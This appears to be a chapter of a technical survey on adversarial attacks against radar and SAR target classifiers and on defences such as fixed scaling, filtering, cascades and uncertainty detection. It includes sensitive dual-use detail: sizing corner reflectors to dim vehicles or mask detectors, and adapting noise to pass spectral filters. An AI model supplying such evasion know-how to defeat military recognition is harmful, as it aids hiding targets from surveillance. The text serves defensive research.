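No scaling rule removes the reflector's side lobes, the weaker streaks that spread from a strong point, both in range and along the flight path. Lemeire and colleagues process their simulated reflectors with a window that keeps side lobes 30 dB below the peak, about 3% of its amplitude. For a reflector of amplitude 10, that leaves streaks of up to 0.3, brighter than the vehicle's body. If the streaks cross the vehicle, they change its actual pixel values as well as its scale.

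### What a measured classifier did

These calculations show how the input changes, but not how often a trained network would misclassify it. A network built only from convolutions, rectifiers (which set negative values to zero) and pooling would assign the same class to a chip and to an exact copy at a tenth of the brightness, because all its class scores would shrink by the same factor. Real networks also add constants at each layer, and these matter more as the input gets fainter, so whether dimming alone fools a classifier has to be measured.

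The closest published measurement is a small experiment in the SMGAA paper. SAR processing usually ends by dividing the image by its maximum, so Peng and colleagues relaxed their usual brightness cap, letting a single scatterer exceed the vehicle's brightest pixel by up to 1.5 dB. They attacked eight networks with 100 chips. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

| Limit on the scatterer, relative to the vehicle's peak | Ratio of amplitudes | Average | Least affected network | Most affected network |
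|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 45.6 | 33 (DenseNet121) | 57 (AlexNet) |
| 0.5 dB | 1.06 | 69.0 | 57 (VGG11) | 77 (SqueezeNet) |
| 1.0 dB | 1.12 | 76.9 | 65 (VGG11) | 82 (ShuffleNetV2) |
| 1.5 dB | 1.19 | 79.3 | 68 (VGG11) | 86 (ShuffleNetV2) |

Making the scatterer only 19% brighter produces a gain of 34 points, most of which comes with the first 6%. Brightness alone is unlikely to explain that first jump, so the treatment of the sum probably changed as well. In their other tests, Peng and colleagues cut every pixel off at 1, so a scatterer on a bright part of the vehicle added almost nothing. Here they appear to have divided by the new maximum instead. If a scatterer of amplitude 1.06 lands on the vehicle's brightest pixel, the sum is 2.06, and the rest of the chip loses about half its brightness. If it lands on dark ground, the loss is only about 6%.

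The experiment therefore changes three things at once, by adding a brighter scatterer, removing the cut-off and dimming the vehicle. Peng and colleagues suggest that the scatterer mainly strengthens misleading features and destroys the original ones inside the network, and that the shift in the image's statistics may also contribute. Two controls would largely separate these effects, one dimming clean chips by the same factors without adding a scatterer and the other adding the brighter scatterers without rescaling. No published test appears to have run either control or tried a reflector ten times as bright as the target. The dimming follows from the formulas, but its separate effect on trained radar classifiers remains unmeasured.

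### Where the known attacks add their echoes

Most published fooling rates omit this effect because the researchers added the false echo after scaling the chip, whereas a real reflector's echo is scaled with the rest of the chip.

In the main SMGAA tests, Peng and colleagues scaled each chip before adding the scatterers and only clipped the sum, so the vehicle could not get darker. The amplitude experiment suggests that, on a system that divides by the maximum, an attacker who included that step in the search would probably do better than the published rates. Scatterers computed without that step might do better or worse, because the network would receive a different image from the one the attacker optimised.

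Ye and colleagues also add the scatterers' image directly to the chip in OTSA, but don't describe clipping or rescaling the result. Their scatterers lie on the vehicle, where the summed pixel values are largest, so the network may have received values above any it saw in training. Rescaling would remove those values but darken the rest of the vehicle. These two effects could raise or lower the success rate, and we can't tell from the paper which would dominate.

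SAIPAS adds a simulated reflector to a recorded image in the same way and does not rescale the image before classification, so dimming did not cause its high fooling rate. The 7.4% fooling rate of randomly placed reflectors does not show that dimming is harmless, because those images were not dimmed either. On a system that divides each image by its maximum, those reflectors would also have darkened every chip in which they were brighter than the vehicle.

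### Raising the detector's threshold

A strong echo can also act one step earlier, before the system cuts out a chip. The usual CFAR detector sets its threshold at $\alpha$ times the average power of the surrounding ring. Suppose the ring has 16 reference cells, each containing noise of average power 1. For a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, $\alpha$ is 12.5. If one cell now contains an echo of power 100, the average becomes

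$$\frac{15 \times 1 + 100}{16} \approx 7.2$$

The threshold rises by the same factor, from 12.5 to about 90. A target of power 50, which was well above the old threshold, is well below the new one, an effect radar engineers call masking.

In a larger ring, one strong cell raises the threshold less. With 56 cells, the same echo raises it only 2.8-fold, from 10 to 28, and the target stays visible. But that echo, with a power of 100, has only ten times the amplitude of the noise. The reflector in the earlier example has about 50,000 times the power of the ground, so even in a ring of 56 cells it would raise the threshold to nearly 9,000 times the ground's power, whereas the brightest point of the vehicle reaches only 500 times.

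The detector that Camilo and colleagues use to pick out suspicious spots is more sensitive still. It computes

$$\lambda = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean of a foreground window of 40 by 40 pixels, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the mean and variance of a background window of 80 by 80. Take a foreground mean of 0.2 and the ground from the earlier example, and leave the foreground out of the background. The score is then 64. One background pixel of amplitude 10 brings it down to about 1.2, because the variance enters without a square root.

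Masking hides a target poorly because the reflector itself triggers the detector, and the system then cuts out a chip around the reflector. An MSTAR chip is about 25 m across, so it would still include a vehicle parked a few metres away, though the vehicle would be off centre and, under min-max scaling, very dark. Masking would work better against a classifier that uses only the middle of the chip. Peng et al. and Ye et al. both test their networks on the central 88 by 88 pixels, about 17 m across. A vehicle 10 m from the reflector could lie mostly outside that square, leaving the network to classify the reflector and some grass, but neither group tested this.

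### Thresholds from a ranked list

A single strong reference cell has little effect on the threshold of an ordered-statistic detector. The detector sorts the $N$ reference cells by power and sets the threshold to a constant times the $k$-th smallest value, rather than their average. With $N = 16$ and $k = 12$, a strong echo in one cell moves that cell to the top of the list, so the twelfth-smallest value shifts at most to the next-larger ordinary cell. Making the echo stronger does not raise the threshold further.

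For noise whose power follows an exponential distribution, as in the simplest speckle model, the false-alarm probability is

$$P_{FA} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-i}{N-i+\alpha}$$

A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 then requires $\alpha \approx 11.1$. The next table compares the two detectors' average thresholds, in multiples of the noise power, and their chances of detecting a target. The target's power fluctuates in the same exponential way, around an average of 50 times the noise power.

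| Detector with 16 cells | Threshold, no strong cell | Threshold, one cell at 100 | Detection, no strong cell | Detection, one cell at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell averaging | 12.5 | 89 | 78% | 17% |
| Ordered statistic, 12th smallest | 14.4 | 16.5 | 75% | 72% |

In uniform surroundings, the ordered statistic lowers the detection rate by about three percentage points, because one ranked value is a less precise estimate of the noise level than an average of 16 cells. The detector also has to sort a list for every pixel it tests, which takes more computation than updating a running average.

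The protection fails when a fifth reference cell is strong, because the twelfth-smallest value then comes from a strong cell instead of ordinary noise, and the threshold jumps to about 1,100. An attacker may not need five reflectors to do this. SAR pixels are often smaller than the resolution, so one reflector brightens a cluster of neighbouring pixels and may fill several adjacent cells of a small ring, even without its side lobes. A defender would have to space the reference cells at least one resolution cell apart or use a much larger ring.

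### How large the reflector must be

The echo's amplitude grows with the square of a reflector's side length, so a tenfold increase in amplitude needs sides about three times as long. On the scale Lemeire and colleagues chose for SAIPAS, a reflector ten times as bright as a vehicle's typical brightest pixel would have sides of about 1.3 m.

That figure depends on their guess about how a small reflector compares with a tank, and a smaller object might be enough. The standard formula for a trihedral with square plates of side $a$ gives a radar cross-section of

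$$\sigma_{RCS} = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

The cross-section is the area of an idealised object that would return the same power, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At 9.6 GHz, a 30 cm trihedral has a cross-section of about 310 m², far larger than its physical area. If the brightest part of the vehicle had a cross-section of 30 m², a value assumed here for illustration, a reflector with ten times the amplitude would need a cross-section of 3,000 m², which a trihedral with 53 cm sides would provide. Measuring real vehicles with a calibrated radar would narrow the range.

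Two people could carry either object, but both are conspicuous. Either would also be the brightest point in the image by a wide margin, and an analyst who looked at the chip would see it at once. The attack therefore works best against a system that processes images without a person checking them. As in SAIPAS, an attacker who doesn't know the flight path needs four reflectors.

Indoors, a small object can be enough if it is close to the radar. In Guendel's signal model, the received amplitude falls with the square of the distance, so an object 2 m from the radar appears nine times as strong as an equally reflective one at 6 m. His logarithmic scale reduces the effect. If a person's echo measures 30 on that scale, another object with ten times the amplitude in the same column would lower the person's normalised value from 1 to 0.75. An aircraft several kilometres away is nearly the same distance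 from the reflector and the vehicle, so the attacker gains nothing from proximity against SAR.

Strong echoes also occur without an attacker. A wall that meets the ground at a right angle acts as a large corner reflector, so a vehicle parked beside a building may be dimmed in the same way. A scaling method that one bright object can upset is therefore worth fixing even if nobody attacks it.

### Fixed scales, robust scales and alarms

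The most direct remedy is to stop computing the scale from the image. If the system divides every chip by a constant $C$ chosen in advance and cuts off whatever exceeds 1,

$$x' = \min(x/C,\,1)$$

then no reflector can change the scale of another pixel. Tatarchenko and Rambach (2023), in *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar*, describe choices of this kind for a car radar that distinguishes cars, pedestrians, cyclists and objects a car can drive over or under. One is to set the limits by hand and clip everything outside them, for instance if an angle cannot exceed 70°. Another, which they use, puts the limits two standard deviations either side of the mean. They call both robust to outliers.

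The second choice is safe from this attack only if the mean and deviation come from the training data. If a system recomputed them for every chip, the reflector in the worked example would raise the upper limit from 0.15 to about 0.24. That is much smaller than the tenfold change under min-max scaling, but it still gives the attacker some control.

Even with fixed limits, an outlier can mislead the classifier directly, without changing the scale. Tatarchenko and Rambach show a recording in which the network mistook a manhole cover for an overhead object such as a bridge. When they deleted the single largest elevation value from the input, which came from a stray reflection, the network classified the cover correctly.

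Fixed scaling needs a radar whose output has a known and stable relation to the strength of the echo. It is hard to study on MSTAR, the field's main dataset, because MSTAR's scale is relative. The network must also handle differences in brightness that per-chip scaling used to remove, such as those between two radars or between simulated and measured images. Some of these differences are predictable, such as the drop in amplitude with distance. An indoor radar measures the distance to each echo, so it could multiply the amplitude by the square of that distance instead of dividing each column by its maximum. That would meet Guendel's aim without letting one object set the scale for the rest.

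Where calibration isn't possible, percentile clipping is the obvious substitute, but it loses detail in the highlights. A vehicle of 7 by 3 m covers about 600 pixels of an MSTAR chip, and clipping turns the 164 brightest pixels white, which removes the differences in strength between them. This loss appears to matter little on MSTAR, since Shaya's networks used this scaling and still reached 98.5% accuracy from the central part of the chip alone.

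An attacker who knows the percentile can try to fill the pixels above it with bright reflectors. In an 88 by 88 chip, the top 1% is 77 pixels. One SMGAA scatterer fills about 50 pixels, and two fill about 79. Two strong reflectors visible at the same time could occupy the whole top 1%, and their blurred edges would then set the upper limit instead of the vehicle. Those edges are much fainter than the peaks, so the vehicle would dim far less than under min-max scaling. Lowering the limit to the 95th percentile would force the attacker to use more reflectors, but it would also turn more of the vehicle white.

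Taking the logarithm of the amplitude on a fixed scale before standardising, rather than after, also helps because the reflector is then no longer an extreme value. In the worked example, it would have a value of 1.33 when the vehicle's peak is 1.00, and one such pixel among 16,384 would change the standard deviation by well under 1%.

A saturation alarm does not change the scaling but flags any chip whose brightest pixel exceeds a set level. It would easily catch a reflector ten times as bright as a vehicle. It would also flag vehicles near buildings, and a flagged chip still has no reliable label, so a person must inspect it or the radar must make another pass. An attacker who knows the level can stay below it. If the level is three times the usual peak, the attacker can still darken a vehicle of ordinary brightness almost threefold. The scatterers that raised SMGAA's fooling rate from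 45.6% to 69.0% were at most 6% brighter than the vehicle's own peak. No practical alarm could detect them, because a vehicle's peak varies far more than that with the viewing angle. The alarm is most useful together with clipping, which keeps large reflectors from affecting the scale while the alarm flags them.

None of these works tests a remedy against an attacker who has designed reflectors to defeat it. The main SMGAA results come close for fixed scaling with a cut-off, because Peng and colleagues computed the scatterers with the clipping in place. A single scatterer still fooled the eight networks 53.7% of the time. Fixing the scaling removes the attacker's easiest method, but the defender still has to deal with false echoes placed where the network is most easily misled.

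## Filtering and denoising the input before classification

To deal with the false echoes themselves, the defender can try to clean the chip before classification. This works with a network that is already in service, and the defender can clean every chip without deciding which ones look suspicious. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020), which deals with camera images, defines the ideal filter $g$ by two conditions:

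$$g(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x_{adv}) = x$$

Filtering aims to leave clean images unchanged and restore attacked images to their clean originals, but no real filter does both. A filter suppresses certain kinds of detail, so it helps only if the attack consists of that detail and the target's echo does not.

### What common filters remove

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's middle value. The table shows how much of each of three added patterns remains after filtering with a 3 by 3 pixel window. The calculations assume a uniform background and, for the Gaussian filter, a standard deviation of one pixel.

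| Added pattern | After the Gaussian filter | After the median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of tiny changes | 1% | 100% |
| One bright pixel | 20% | 0% |
| Smooth spot with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels | 79% | 80% |

Each filter misses a different pattern. The median filter fails to remove the checkerboard because each pixel and its four diagonal neighbours have the same value and make up five of the nine pixels in the window. Neither filter changes the smooth spot much, and this is the shape of a scatterer in a SAR image. The radar's bandwidth and the length of its flight path set the width of that spot for both real and false echoes. A filter strong enough to erase a false scatterer would therefore also erase the vehicle's own bright points.

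Speckle filters are even kinder to false scatterers. The Lee filter, a standard one, computes

$$\hat x = \bar x + k(x-\bar x), \qquad k = 1 - \frac{C_u^2}{C_x^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the local mean, $C_x$ is the local standard deviation divided by that mean, and $C_u$ is the value that speckle alone would give. On grass the two ratios are about equal, so $k$ is near 0 and the filter outputs the mean. Around a bright point, $C_x$ might be 2. With $C_u = 0.52$, the usual value for an unaveraged amplitude image, $k$ is 0.93 and the point passes almost unchanged. Engineers designed the filter to preserve strong scatterers, and it can't tell who put them there.

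JPEG compression removes faint detail by rounding. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of cosine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step for that pattern. The steps are usually larger for finer patterns, so a weak, fine-grained perturbation often rounds to zero, while the strong patterns from a bright scatterer remain.

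A denoising autoencoder learns its filter from data by training a network to reconstruct clean examples from corrupted copies. It can remove noise that simple averaging would miss, but only if the noise makes the input look different from the clean examples it was trained on. A perturbation that adds one bright spot to an image of a tank may remain, because the result can still look like a clean image of a tank. *NADD* (2026) describes a drawback of stronger cleaning with diffusion models, which mask the perturbation with random noise and then reconstruct the image. If they add too much noise, the reconstruction can belong to another class.

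Good results on random noise don't show that a classifier can resist adversarial attacks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust high resolution range profile recognition method for radar targets*, built denoising-autoencoder layers into a range-profile classifier and got 96.14% accuracy with noise as strong as the signal, but that noise wasn't chosen to mislead the network. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, trained two networks with equally strong random noise on the input, and small PGD perturbations still reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

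### False scatterers after filtering

Peng and colleagues ran the earliest of the filter tests described here, on the scatterers from SMGAA. They finished each attack on the unfiltered network, then altered the attacked image and classified it again. The four alterations were weak random noise (standard deviation 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale), a Gaussian filter, a median filter, and shrinking the image to 88 by 88 pixels before enlarging it again. The filters covered 3 by 3 pixels on AConvNet, which takes the chip at its original size, and 7 by 7 on the seven networks that take it enlarged to 224 by 224. The table gives the average fooling rates, in percent, over the eight networks, with the pixel attacks set to match three scatterers.

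| Attack | Unaltered | Noise | Gaussian | Median | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, 1 scatterer | 53.7 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 53.7 |
| SMGAA, 2 scatterers | 77.1 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| SMGAA, 3 scatterers | 87.2 | 86.8 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 49.4 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| PGD limited to a few pixels | 80.4 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 83.1 |

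The median filter was the most effective of the four, but attacks with three scatterers still fooled the networks 62.7% of the time. The filter almost eliminated the effect of PGD. For practical purposes it completely removed the few-pixel attack, as the worked example with a single bright pixel suggests.

The resizing column compares the attacks unfairly, because SMGAA produces its images at 88 by 88 pixels and shrinking them to that size changes nothing. PGD worked on the enlarged images, so it could add detail that the original chip has too few pixels to hold. Its success rate fell from 53.8% to 8.5% after resizing, which means that most of its success depended on such detail.

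Whether an attack survives these filters depends mainly on the width of its changes rather than their physical realism. The speckle-variant attack follows no scattering model, yet it survives better than the physically realistic scatterers. It smooths its gradient with a Gaussian window of 15 by 15 pixels at every step, which gives it broad patterns.

Peng and colleagues don't report how the filters affect clean chips, but their C&W results give a good idea of it. The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and after Gaussian filtering the networks misclassified only 0.2% of the attacked images. The filter alone can hardly have caused more errors than that. However, all eight networks had classified these chips correctly, so filtering could cause more errors on difficult ones.

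None of the attacks took the filters into account, so the table shows the best case for the filters. An attacker who included a Gaussian filter in SMGAA's search could follow the gradient through it and would probably do better than 70.4%.

### A claim about six defences

Su, Quan and colleagues claim in *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR* (*Journal of Radars*, April 2026) that their perturbation stays effective under six defence strategies. If these were six different filters, the result would seriously weaken the case for preprocessing.

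The attack is a transfer attack on pixels. The team split MSTAR roughly in half between the attacker and the victim, and computed perturbations on several substitute networks at once. They then searched for the best compromise between low victim accuracy and a small visible change, which they measured with LPIPS, a score that compares two images through the features of a neural network and is 0 for identical images. Finally, they used the object detector YOLOv10 to find the strength at which the perturbation becomes noticeable. At the strength they chose, 0.031, LPIPS was 0.407 and accuracy fell to 28.81%, compared with 10% for guessing.

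The next table shows what the team lists as defence strategies.

| Strategy | Accuracy | LPIPS | Perturbation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.90% | 0.469 | 0.0369 |
| I-FGSM (repeated FGSM) | 23.25% | 0.444 | 0.0342 |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 24.05% | 0.439 | 0.0338 |
| NI-FGSM (with a look-ahead step) | 25.19% | 0.431 | 0.0330 |
| PGD | 27.41% | 0.416 | 0.0315 |
| VT (with steadier gradients) | 28.81% | 0.407 | 0.0310 |

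All six names belong to attack algorithms, not filters. The rows probably don't represent adversarial training on examples from each attack, because the strength differs from row to row and accuracy falls steadily as it rises. The NI-FGSM row also has the same strength (0.0330) and accuracy (25.19%) that Su and colleagues list for the detector DETR in a separate comparison of object detectors. This match would be very unlikely if the classifier had been trained differently for each row.

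The classifier probably stayed the same while the team varied the examples used to train the perturbation detector. If so, the six rows show how strong a perturbation can be before it is detected. They do not show that it would survive smoothing, compression or a denoising autoencoder, so they shouldn't count as evidence against any of these.

### Three defences in a row

A defender can combine cleaning with other measures. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, do this for range profiles, using 6,000 measured samples of three types of aircraft or other air targets. Their cascade has three parts, which act at different points:

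1. Fast adversarial training changes the network's weights before it goes into service. "Fast" versions usually train on examples from a single gradient step, where PGD would need many.
2. A denoising autoencoder cleans each profile on its way to the classifier.
3. An anomaly detector checks for signs of an attack afterwards.

The cascade reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 2.1 percentage points and increased delay by less than 20%. Keeping both effects small matters for a radar that has to classify a fast-moving aircraft with a small network.

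The 9.2% figure is for the whole cascade and doesn't show how much each stage contributes. If every attack succeeded without the cascade, three independent stages that each stopped 55% of the attacks reaching them would leave about 9%, but so would one stage that stopped 91% and two that stopped none. In the second case, a defender could remove the two ineffective stages without losing protection. Testing the cascade with each stage removed in turn would show which case applies.

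The anomaly detector also makes it harder to define a successful defence. If a flagged profile counts as a failed attack, the defence protects partly by refusing to classify, and an attacker who only wants the aircraft to go unidentified still succeeds. Counting flagged profiles this way would also require reporting a false-alarm rate alongside the clean accuracy.

Shen and colleagues test their network against FGSM, PGD and transferred examples, but report no attack designed for the full cascade. Such an attack would use the gradient through both the autoencoder and the adversarially trained network while keeping the anomaly score low. These requirements may conflict, which is the best argument for a cascade, but only an adaptive test could show how much.

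### A spectral filter and an attack that passes it

Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, filtered the input to a radar classifier, showed that this weakened their attack, and then redesigned the attack to bypass the filter.

The attacked system is a short-range ultra-wideband radar of the kind a vehicle could use to recognise obstacles. It sends pulses of a few nanoseconds at 3 to 4 GHz and works over 6 to 10 metres. Each obstacle distorts the returning pulse according to its shape, size and material. The team recorded cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus over three months and trained a small convolutional network on 800 recordings of 660 samples each. The network correctly classified 99.31% of another 294 recordings.

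The attacker stands nearby and transmits noise towards the receiver. He knows the network's weights but not when the radar will send or receive. The attack success rate here is one minus the network's accuracy, so it includes the few errors the network makes without an attack.

The attack is easy with perfect timing. PGD noise computed for each recording succeeded 87% of the time with a budget of 0.002 and 98% with 0.01. Such noise is impractical because the attacker would have to compute it before knowing the echo. Universal noise, which uses one pattern for all recordings, needs a larger budget but succeeded 92% of the time at 0.05.

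Timing errors ruin both. A random delay cut the success rate of the PGD noise at 0.002 from 87% to 1%. The peaks and troughs of the noise no longer lined up with the parts of the echo they were meant to change, so the success rate fell without the network becoming more robust.

The remedy is to include the delay in the search. The attacker broadcasts one pattern $\delta$ in a continuous loop, so a delay of $k$ samples only rotates it. He then builds the pattern as follows:

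1. He takes a recording, picks a random $k$ and adds the rotated pattern.
2. If the network still gives the right class, he follows the gradient until it makes an error.
3. He rotates the change back to the original position and adds it to the pattern.
4. He cuts off any value above the budget and moves on to the next recording.

The result works for most delays because no single delay dominates the sum. SAIPAS likewise averages the loss over many viewing angles.

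Genuine echoes occupy a limited range of frequencies, so a defender can remove signal content outside that range. Guesmi and Alouani measured the band that holds 95% of the power of the clean recordings. Their filter transforms each incoming signal into its frequencies, deletes everything outside the band and transforms what remains back into a signal. It caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on clean signals. The shift-resistant noise had spread far beyond the band because the attacker's search did not confine it there. The filter cut the success of this noise by 20 points and that of ordinary universal noise by 34 points.

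An attacker who knows the filter has a simple way round it. The filter $F$ is linear, so

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) + F(\delta)$$

If the noise $\delta$ lies entirely within the filter's passband, the filter $F$ leaves it unchanged ($F(\delta)=\delta$). The attacker therefore runs the defender's filter on the noise after every update, then clips the result to the budget. The final clipping can push a little energy back outside the band, but the filter still hardly changes the noise.

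The next table shows the exchange at a budget of 0.05. Guesmi and Alouani give some results only as differences, so the approximate values assume these differences are percentage points measured from 92%.

| Noise | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Perfect timing, no filter | 92% |
| Universal | Random delay, no filter | about 56% |
| Shift-resistant | Random delay, no filter | about 86% |
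| Shift-resistant | Random delay, filter | about 66% |
| Shift-resistant and kept within the band | Random delay, filter | 84% |

The adaptive attack regained almost all of the success rate it had lost to the filter. Without that test, the results up to the fourth row would have suggested that the filter lowers the success rate by about a quarter with no loss of accuracy on clean signals.

The filter fails because the band it must pass is wide enough for an attack. The radar takes 7.69 billion samples a second, which can represent frequencies up to about 3.85 GHz. If the pass band starts near 3 GHz, the attacker can still choose about 145 of the original 660 independent numbers. SMGAA fools most networks with 21 such numbers. A narrower band would leave the attacker fewer numbers to choose, but it would also remove parts of the echo that distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian.

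Guesmi and Alouani then consider a defender who monitors the band for unexpected transmissions. Noise concentrated in a narrow band stands out to such a defender, so they shortened the noise bursts. With a budget of 0.03, a burst of 50 samples had an average spectral magnitude of 0.067, compared with 0.262 for 600 samples. Shorter bursts also fooled the network less often. The experiment measured only the noise's strength and didn't include a monitoring device, so it doesn't show that a short burst would go unnoticed.

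In the same study, adversarial training with a budget of 0.002 helped against weak noise but failed against strong noise, especially when the attacker kept broadcasting. This is a mild test of the attack, because a network trained at 0.002 is unlikely to withstand a budget many times larger.

The attack rates appear to come from adding noise to recordings in software. Guesmi and Alouani say the attack also works at different distances if the transmitter is powerful enough, but they give no figures for this. They report that it fails without a clear line of sight. The dataset is also small. These limitations don't weaken the conclusion about the filter, because the attack and the defence were tested under the same conditions.

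Some defences use frequencies to detect an attack instead of removing it. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, found that attacked and clean SAR images differ in the frequency domain. Their method uses this difference to pick out some attacked images, then checks the rest with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. It detected at least 95.73% of the attacked images. An attacker could add the frequency check to the search for an attack, much as Guesmi and Alouani added their filter, but would still have to get past both networks.

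### Discarding the timing of a movement

Instead of filtering the input, a defender can choose a different representation of the radar signal, one that omits information an attacker could exploit. Czerkawski and colleagues tested this on 1,752 recordings of six human activities, including walking, falling and picking up an object. The usual input is a micro-Doppler spectrogram $S(v,t)$, with the frequency shift expressed as a speed $v$. The alternative, a cadence-velocity diagram, shows how often each speed recurs:

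$$C(v,f) = \left|\sum_t S(v,t)\,e^{-j2\pi f t}\right|$$

If the movement starts a little later, every term in the sum gains the same phase factor. Taking the absolute value removes this factor, so the diagram is nearly the same whenever the movement starts. A swinging arm still appears as a speed that recurs about once a second.

The team trained two convolutional networks, A and B, on each input. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.1, and separately shifted the recordings in time by up to 20 steps of 4 to 8 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

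| Input | Training | Clean (A / B) | PGD (A / B) | Time shift (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Ordinary | 86 / 89 | 0 / 0 | 76 / 77 |
| Spectrogram | On PGD examples | 79 / 84 | 20 / 40 | 58 / 78 |
| Cadence-velocity | Ordinary | 88 / 85 | 58 / 27 | 85 / 86 |
| Cadence-velocity | On PGD examples | 87 / 87 | 81 / 80 | 83 / 86 |

Dropping the timing barely reduced accuracy on clean data and removed most of the sensitivity to delay. Combined with adversarial training, it kept accuracy under PGD at about 80%, twice the best result for spectrograms with the same training. Attacks also transferred less well between networks. Adversarial examples computed on one ordinary network cut the other's accuracy to about 40% with spectrograms, but only to 85% (A) and 79% (B) with cadence-velocity diagrams.

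This is better evidence than most filter tests provide, because PGD appears to have worked directly on the diagram that enters the network, so the transform didn't hide the gradient from the attacker. The weakness is the attack budget. A change of 0.1 may be large in a spectrogram but small in a cadence-velocity diagram, where summing over time can produce much larger values, and Czerkawski and colleagues don't say how they scaled the two. A fairer test would let the attacker change the radar signal by a fixed amount, then compute both inputs from the changed signal.

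The cadence-velocity diagram also keeps the speed axis, which can mislead a classifier. When the team shifted the spectrogram of a person picking up an object along that axis, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. They had learned to associate walking with a particular speed and relied little on the pattern of limb movement. An attacker who could shift the frequency of the echo might exploit this whether or not the input includes timing information. The team did not repeat the speed test on cadence-velocity diagrams.

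### Warping the background

The ground is the obvious thing to discard from a SAR image. Networks trained on MSTAR use background clutter to tell vehicles apart, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, designed an attack to exploit this reliance. SRAW bends the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, without adding anything to it.

The attack divides the chip into nine equal squares and puts a control point at the centre of each. Moving a point shifts the image around it, and a smooth interpolation formula, the thin-plate spline, determines the shift between points. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each point's position and moves the points to increase the loss. The middle point, which sits on the vehicle, may move only a little, while the other eight have more freedom because people look at the vehicle and are less likely to notice distorted grass.

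In white-box tests on eight networks, SRAW succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for PGD. Its advantage grew when Zhang and colleagues added defences to one of the networks, ResNet. One defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the chip with different random noise and takes the most common answer. DeCoWa, an earlier attack, also uses warping, but only to help compute a pixel perturbation. The table shows success rates in percent.

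| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.5 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 79.1 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 46.2 |
| DeCoWa | 76.5 | 43.6 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| SRAW | 81.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

JPEG compression took 33 points off PGD and three off SRAW. A warped chip contains the same speckle and bright points in slightly different places, so compression has little to remove. A denoiser would have the same problem. *NAPPure* (2025) argues more generally, for camera images, that standard purification methods address perturbations added to the image. Randomised smoothing barely helped against any of the four attacks, and DeCoWa was slightly more effective with it than without it. Only adversarial training made a clear difference against SRAW, even though the networks had trained on PGD examples rather than warped chips.

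Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed each attack with the defence in place. If they didn't, an adaptive attacker might do even better, particularly against JPEG compression.

It is less certain that SRAW works through the background, because the outer control points also deform the vehicle. In a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, neighbouring points are about 43 pixels apart. If the left and right columns each move outwards by 4 pixels and the middle stays still, everything between them stretches by 9%, and a vehicle 35 pixels long grows to 38. The team found that the attack succeeds more often when either the middle point or the outer points are allowed to move further, which fits either explanation. Warping only the ground and pasting the vehicle back unchanged would separate the two.

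If the background makes the classifier vulnerable, the defender can mask it out before classification and train the network on masked chips. This would stop any attack that relies only on the ground. It would also remove reflectors well clear of the vehicle, but these are less dangerous. In the SMGAA tests, scatterers that started on the ground worked less than half as often as those that started on the vehicle or in its shadow. Masking would not remove OTSA's scatterers, because OTSA keeps them all on the vehicle, which the mask must leave unchanged.

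An attacker can also manipulate the mask. If the mask is made with Otsu's method, a strong reflector can shift the brightness threshold just as it shifts a detector's. A reflector that touches the vehicle's outline may be included in the mask, while dim parts of the vehicle are left out. A fixed window around the target avoids this but includes more of the surrounding ground.

SRAW for now threatens only finished images, because an attacker cannot warp the terrain itself. Zhang and colleagues call a physical version challenging, but suggest deceptive jamming as a possible route. An intruder who can alter image chips inside the victim's system could use SRAW today, and none of the filters tested so far would do much to stop the attack.

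## Detecting attacked images by the model's uncertainty

A false scatterer can pass through a filter because it has the same shape as a real one. The defender can instead leave the chips unchanged and flag suspicious ones for a person to check before anyone acts on the label. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye and colleagues do this with Bayesian neural networks, which label each chip and estimate how well the training data cover that kind of chip. They try to detect OTSA, an attack that adds one to three computed scatterers on the vehicle.

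### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight in the network. Many other sets of weights would fit the same few thousand chips about equally well, and these sets can disagree about a chip unlike any in the training data. A Bayesian network keeps a whole probability distribution over the weights $w$. It starts from a prior $P(w)$, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior by Bayes' theorem:

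$$P(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(\mathcal{D})}$$

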